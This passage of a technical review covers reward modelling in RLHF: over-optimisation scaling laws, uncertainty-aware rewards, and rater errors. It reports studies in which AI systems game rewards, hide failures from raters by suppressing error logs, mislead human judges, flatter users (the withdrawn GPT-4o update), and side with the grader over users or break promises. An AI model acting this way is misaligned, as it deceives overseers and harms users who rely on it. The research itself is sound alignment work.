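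Some newer methods use comparisons to write the rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from human choices between pairs of outputs. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics, and a checking step tests whether each one supports the person's choice. A judge then applies the resulting criteria to new pairs, and training gives the winner a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. People can read the criteria, unlike the reasons behind a neural reward model's score, but the fixed rewards don't reflect how much better the winner was.

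Other methods leave people out of this step. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge model to apply rubrics. Several leading AI models score the same responses, and the judge is rewarded for matching their median score on each criterion.

Verifiable rewards and rubrics also bring back the problem that led Fürnkranz and colleagues to use comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that being able to check an answer doesn't determine how much to reward it, or how to weigh correctness against style or length. A rubric with ten criteria needs a rule for combining ten judgements into one number. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how many points to subtract for a factual error, much as Zhao and colleagues had to decide how many to subtract for a death.

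## 2022 to 2026: over-optimisation and the return of uncertainty estimates

A policy trained to maximize a reward will produce responses whose scores are too high, whether the reward comes from comparisons or from a rubric. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses will score about 4.6 above average, but its quality will be only about 2.3 above average, because half of the variance in scores comes from error.

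In general, if $X$ is a response's true quality, $Z$ is the error, and both are normal with mean 0, a response with score $\hat x$ has an expected quality of

$$E[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Errors of this kind make scores too optimistic, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors behave differently, for instance by growing as responses become more unusual. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may extend the trend to answers far longer than any that raters saw. A policy can then raise its score by writing extremely long answers.

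### A gold reward model in place of people

Finding where quality starts to fall would take a huge number of human judgements at many stages of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

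They optimized in two ways. The first was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. They used $d$, the square root of a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, to measure how far it had moved. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

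With $a$ and $b$ for the fitted constants, which differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the damage from over-optimisation. Here is the best-of-*n* curve for the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$:

| Responses sampled, *n* | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
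|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at $d=a/2b=2$, or about 147 responses. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, and choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula for this curve cannot be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

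Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data. The best evidence for them is therefore that the best-of-*n* formula, chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

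The KL penalty, which InstructGPT also used, let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve its gold score over that of an unpenalized policy at the same divergence. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not steer it away from the reward model's errors.

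Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. Suppose the researchers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and fit a new reward model before each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(a-b\ln\frac dk\right)=d\,(a-b\ln d)+b\,d\ln k.$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. This agrees with what Christiano and colleagues saw in Atari games, though Gao and colleagues had not tested the two assumptions.

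### How much optimization the data can support

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted this family of methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

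Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in average quality cannot exceed

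$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and nothing is known about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average.

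Extra data therefore helps only a little. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which raises the possible gain by a factor of about 1.4. The KL budget should also grow slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy reached closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. But a curve based on $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the square root than for the general finding that gains grow very slowly with data, which it supports well.

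### Ensembles of reward models

A Gaussian process's standard deviation grows with distance from its data, and training can subtract a multiple of it from the score. In the earlier example of a running robot, subtracting two standard deviations gives the unseen speed of 10 metres per second a score of about −2, so training doesn't steer the agent towards that speed.

Since kernels on raw text work badly, researchers looked for other ways to estimate uncertainty. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores. Hahami and colleagues describe three rules from that work: take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the lowest score is −2, and the mean minus the sample variance is −1.6.

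Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions for best-of-*n* sampling and PPO, but their title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. They also reported that taking the lowest score can work worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

Ensemble members often start from the same pretrained network and differ only in their random seeds, the order of their data or their last layers. If that network represents long answers and thorough answers in nearly the same way, and the comparisons include no long, bad answers, every member will overrate a long, bad answer. Five such models might score it 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. The standard deviation is 0.07, so all three rules leave the score at about 4.

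The models in an ensemble can also give different scores while agreeing about every comparison. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward, so one model may score every response 4 points higher than another. *RewardUQ* points out that this offset inflates the ensemble's standard deviation. It therefore trains its ensembles with an extra loss term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards opposite sides of zero.

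### A Gaussian process on top of a language model

A method that needs less compute uses one network and puts a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. The frozen language model turns a prompt and response into a list of features $z$. The reward is $r=\theta^{\top}z$, and the weights have a normal prior, $\theta\sim N(0,\lambda^{-1}I)$.

This is a Gaussian process. The rewards of any set of responses are weighted sums of the same normal variables, so they are jointly normal with mean 0 and covariance

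$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta^{\top}z,\;\theta^{\top}z'\big)=\frac{z^{\top}z'}{\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is called a linear kernel. With a Bradley–Terry likelihood, the result is Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 model with a linear kernel in place of the squared-exponential one and a logit link in place of the probit. The fitting method is also theirs, the Laplace approximation, here applied to the weights. The curvature at the most probable weights is

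$$H=\lambda I+\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,(z_k^+-z_k^-)(z_k^+-z_k^-)^{\top},$$

where $z_k^+$ and $z_k^-$ are the features of the winner and loser of comparison $k$, and $p_k$ is the fitted probability of that result. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then $\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$. The matrix has one row per feature instead of one per response, so extra comparisons do not make it larger. This avoids the cubic growth in computation that limited the 2005 method.

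With two features, $\lambda=1$, and a single comparison in which the winner exceeds the loser by 1 on the first feature and matches it on the second, the most probable weights are 0.40 and 0. A response with features (1, 0) then has an estimated reward of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.90, and a response with features (10, 0) has an estimated reward of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 9.0. An optimizer that subtracts one standard deviation would score the first response −0.5 and the second −5.0, so it would prefer the first. With a linear kernel, as here, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, whereas with a squared-exponential kernel it can never exceed its prior value.

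The method covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. If the frozen network gives a correct proof and a subtly wrong one the same features, the difference between their rewards is zero, with no uncertainty, however few comparisons the model was trained on. Ensembles with shared pretraining have a less extreme version of this problem.

The method in *RewardUQ* is mathematically close to the one in the 2005 paper, but *RewardUQ* credits it to recent work on language models and does not cite that paper. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) do cite Chu and Ghahramani in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, and present their own version of the Bayesian head as a way to combine preferential Bayesian optimization with RLHF.

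### *RewardUQ*: four methods compared

Most earlier papers had tried a single way of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four:

- an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout the language model
- a model trained by direct preference optimization, with parts of its last layer switched off at random to produce varying scores
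- the Bayesian linear head

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark. They used Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but ran the adapter and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion because those methods required too much computation. Each method gave an interval for every reward, and a prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses did not overlap. The main score rose with confident predictions that were right and fell with confident ones that were wrong.

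The Bayesian head performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks outperformed it on the 62,000-comparison dataset. Gains diminished with larger language models, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

The starting network made a bigger difference. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When it had not, they did worse than the other two methods. This is plausible, since a frozen network's features must already contain the information needed to tell good answers from bad. But the networks already trained as reward models had been trained on about 26 million comparisons, nearly a hundred times as many as in the largest of the three datasets, so part of their advantage must come from the extra data.

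These tests also used a simplified Bayesian head, which left the factors $p_k(1-p_k)$ out of the curvature to save computation. These factors are never larger than 1/4, so leaving them out treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the example with two features, the standard deviation for (1, 0) would fall from 0.90 to 0.71. *RewardUQ* multiplies the standard deviations by an adjustable factor, which can make up for some of this.

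Checking whether two intervals overlap also ignores the covariance between the rewards, which Chu and Ghahramani's prediction formula includes. In the same example, the rewards for responses with features (10, 0) and (9, 0) have standard deviations of 9.0 and 8.1, so their intervals overlap almost entirely. But the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.9, because both rewards depend on the same uncertain weight.

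*RewardUQ* did not use any of these models to train a policy, so that the quality of the estimates could be judged separately from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in benchmarks for uncertainty in language models generally. Most measure whether the estimates are accurate, but few measure whether a system that acts on them does better. The two results can differ, since a system that relies on badly calibrated estimates may amplify their errors.

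### Choosing questions for language models

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of comparisons a developer has to pay for. Cercola and colleagues fitted a Bayesian head with about 512 weights to a very small language model, Pythia-70M, and used it to choose which of the model's responses to compare. They sampled a plausible reward for each response and took the response with the highest one. They compared it with either another strong response or the one that made the result most uncertain, and a parameter set the balance between these two options.

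The table shows how often the resulting reward models correctly predicted which of two responses a labeller would prefer.

| Comparisons | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, best setting | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. All five settings beat random pairs with both 1,400 and 3,500 comparisons, which suggests a real benefit, but how large it is remains very uncertain. With random pairs, accuracy was lower after 3,500 comparisons than after 1,400, probably because of noise. The best setting with 3,500 comparisons always chose a strong rival, regardless of how uncertain the result was, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimates. Another reward model provided the labels, and Cercola and colleagues did not report whether the policy improved.

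They also compared their neural network with a Gaussian process on a standard optimization problem, using simulated preferences. In two dimensions, the network's final error was 44 per cent lower on average. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions, while the network completed all 4,000.

### Two reward models from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian priors to change what the reward model learns. The model scores each response as a weighted sum of factors, with all factors and weights non-negative. The priors push most of these values towards zero, which should remove features that are only accidentally linked to quality, such as length.

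With a 2-billion-parameter network trained on 40,000 comparisons, the method predicted 74.2 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 68.8 per cent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 69.9 per cent for an ensemble. With a newer network and ten times the data, the gain over the ordinary model shrank from 5.4 points to 2.2. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

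In a best-of-*n* test, the ordinary model's choices received lower scores from the gold model as the KL divergence rose, but the new model's choices did not. The results from reinforcement learning are less clear. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with PPO and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points on eight benchmarks, but the individual results in the same table give average gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. Two-thirds of the larger gain came from a single trivia benchmark. For the second language model, four of the five rival methods had higher averages.

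Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's answer 51 per cent of the time and the original model's answer 31 per cent of the time. This shows that the training helped, but the comparison did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead proposed using uncertainty during reinforcement learning. They start from GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's average, so a single wrong score can distort the results for the whole group. In their example, four responses have an average score of 9, with a padded answer wrongly receiving 20 and a good, brief one receiving 8. GRPO then discourages the good answer, which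 is 0.15 standard deviations below the average, and strongly encourages the padded one, which is 1.66 above it.

Their reward model predicts a range for each score. They check the width of the ranges on held-out ratings, then multiply each response's result by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is the estimated variance of true quality within the group and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ comes from the width of that response's range. If the signal variance is 4 and the padded answer's noise variance is 36, the factor is 0.1, and the answer has little influence on training.

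They tested the ranges on three datasets by scoring each method on the half of the responses for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest. On HelpSteer, the new model explained 54 per cent of the variation in ratings in its half, compared with 40 per cent for an ensemble in its own half. The new model also did best on the other two datasets.

According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments include no reinforcement learning, and a broader evaluation is left to future work. The held-out ratings also concern responses like those in the training data. When reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such responses, the check no longer guarantees accurate ranges, although this is when accuracy matters most.

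### Optimism or pessimism

Even with a perfect estimate of uncertainty, training still needs one number for each response. Hahami and colleagues show that two reasonable arguments about how to choose that number lead to opposite answers. Suppose a response's reward has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the KL weight β is 0.5.

One argument starts from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. When $r$ is uncertain, we can average this factor over its possible values. The exponential rises so steeply that a chance of a very high reward adds more to the average than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. The effective reward is

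$$\beta\ln E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}=1+\frac{1}{2\times0.5}=2.$$

The other argument imagines an adversary who can replace the reward's distribution with a worse one, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from the original. The adversary's best move is to shift the mean from 1 to −1. The divergence is then 2, which costs 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the total is −1 + 1 = 0. In general,

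$$-\beta\ln E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose this response and another, whose reward is known to be exactly 1, start out equally likely. When choosing between the two, the optimistic policy gives the uncertain response 88 per cent of the time, and the pessimistic policy gives it 12 per cent of the time. The ordinary objective leaves them equally likely, because the uncertain response's average reward is also 1.

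Whether optimism or pessimism about uncertain rewards is better depends on whether mistakes will be corrected. A learner choosing what to show a rater can be optimistic, as expected improvement and APRIL's selection rule are, because the rater will reject a bad option. Hahami and colleagues recommend pessimism when a policy is trained on a fixed reward model, because no rater corrects the policy's mistakes.

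The pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues includes all three rules from Coste and colleagues. It approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance multiplied by $1/(2\beta)$, a coefficient that Coste and colleagues had left to be tuned. This value comes from using the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, which Hahami and colleagues did for simplicity, though they note that the two need not be equal.

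The normal formula can be far too pessimistic when the scores are not normal. For the ten models of which eight give a score of 2 and two give −2, the exact pessimistic reward is −1.2 when β = 0.5 and −1.6 when β = 0.25. The normal formula gives −1.6 and −4.5, and −4.5 is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even the variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent when estimated from five models. They ran no experiments, so it is not known whether their value for the penalty works better than a tuned one.

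### When all the raters are wrong

Uncertainty estimates cannot correct an error that all the raters share. The experiment by Gao and colleagues excluded such errors, because the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. They called this the main limitation of their work, since real people may choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

Suppose every rater has an 80 per cent chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A Bradley–Terry model will estimate that the wrong answer is better by $\ln4\approx1.39$, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 after 100 comparisons and about 0.025 after 10,000. As comparisons accumulate, a pessimistic learner would subtract less from the wrong answer's score, and the members of an ensemble would agree more closely. Epistemic uncertainty describes how far an estimate might move if the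 same kind of rater made more comparisons, and here more comparisons would only confirm the mistake.

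## 2017 to 2026: raters who are misled or flattered

Raters often share an error because they all have the same incomplete information, or because the answer they are judging has persuaded them. The early methods assumed that raters see everything that matters and that the behaviour shown to them does not bias their judgement.

### The hand in front of the camera

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot had to grasp an object while raters compared video clips of its attempts. OpenAI reports that the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters could not judge depth well enough to notice.

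The raters were judging honestly and probably consistently, so more comparisons from the same camera would have kept rewarding the trick. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

### Why hiding a failure can win

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of failure mathematically. In their model, the rater sees only an observation $O(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares trajectories by their average return under that belief:

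$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

Here $G$ is the true return, and $B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))$ is the probability the rater gives to $\tau'$ after seeing $O(\tau)$. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. Suppose a rater who sees such a log thinks the two explanations equally likely. With one choice of the example's rewards, the returns are:

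| After installing the drivers | True return | Return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the assistant has hidden the error | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops without trying | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but the rater values it at −2, the average of −5 and 1. With a logit link, the rater prefers it to the admitted failure 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a rater who could see everything.

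If the installation succeeds half the time, the average return is (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 with error messages left on and (11 − 5)/2 = 3 with them suppressed. These averages appear to the rater to be 3.5 and 4.5, so training selects the policy that hides errors.

Lang and colleagues proved that whenever partial observation leads training to a worse policy, at least one of two things has happened. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's returns, and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. If $J$ is the policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average return as the rater sees it, then

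$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-.$$

When training selects another policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Either the rater overestimates the selected policy more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less, which they call overjustification because the policy gives up some real value to make a better impression.

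Making the rater more suspicious can replace one fault with the other. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. If the rater is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping appears to the rater to be worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying openly is worth 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because the open attempt shows that the assistant is not hiding anything.

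Lang and colleagues simulated four cases where ordinary training missed the best policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs and tried to correct for them found the best policy in three, one of them partly by luck. It failed in the first example above, where the installation succeeds half the time. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, adding 100 to the return for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the return for success without it changes none of the rater's answers, so no number of comparisons can rule out a reward that favours suppression.

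These were toy problems with a simulated rater, and nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly. The theorem also does not establish how often such failures occur in practice. But because it assumes unlimited data, it shows that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not prevent them. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which learns from the same comparisons.

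### A preference for agreement

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with its user or flatters them at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this behaviour in five chatbots. When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

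To see whether human comparisons encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted what amounts to a Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility. It predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

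A further test used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and one that argued persuasively for it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes. They could not look up facts to check whether an answer was true. The persuasive answers were also unusually good, because a reward model had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

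Five people judged each pair. Combining their votes helps only when most people are right. If each person independently picks the true answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues therefore doubted that more feedback from non-experts would be enough to remove sycophancy.

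The other assumption fails when an answer flatters its rater, because the answer then changes the judgment used to rate it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

However, agreement is often the right response, and the 2023 analysis did not separate justified from unjustified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction for three datasets, using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

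The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data, Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment collects comparisons from annotators in five countries.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
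| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was fairly weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, although Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. The overall pattern makes it hard to attribute sycophancy to a general human liking for flattery. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

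More comparisons could help if developers chose them well. A reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data to prevent this. Extra examples of invalid claims would help only if raters recognized them as invalid.

### Wrong answers that people accept

A policy trained on such judgements might become better at persuading people without becoming better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of that size wrote code.

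The researchers had 35 people judge the reading answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, allowing ten. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The training rewards for reading came from two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

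| Training reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before | After | All judgements that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised the rate at which human judges approved the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become careless. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs could pass every test the judges thought of.

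In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll describe a serious flaw in the experiment. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore could not reliably reward correct answers, so the main thing it could reward was a plausible argument.

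Fluri and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, but used a newer model as the policy, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy. But even with the cut passages, the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy, so the original result also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

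According to the ICLR Blogposts critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately and that this was realistic, though their paper had not mentioned it. The critique also notes that the training cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Fluri and colleagues reran the training in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The people in the original study were misled, but the results provide little evidence about RLHF in which the reward model has the information it needs. They are better evidence of what a policy learns when its judge cannot check the facts. More comparisons without the passage would only have taught the reward model more about what a convincing argument looks like.

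### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

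Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

Both assumptions failed. Users were judging answers about their own ideas and feelings, so the answers could sway them. They also gave feedback before they could know whether the advice was good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

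OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a shortage of feedback was hardly the cause. More clicks would only have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely. A few experienced testers noticed something that had not shown up in the trial with users. OpenAI has since said that it will give such judgements more weight, test for sycophancy before each release, and block a release if there are concerns about the model's behaviour.

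### Models that side with the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

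The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader, which in their study was an automatic program. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses a style that the grader supposedly likes, and $R_2$ is the rate at which the second copy uses the same style when the grader supposedly dislikes it, the measure of reward-seeking is

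$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the other party's. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users shared it. Putting the preferences in the documents also kept them out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognize a test.

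Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

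| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

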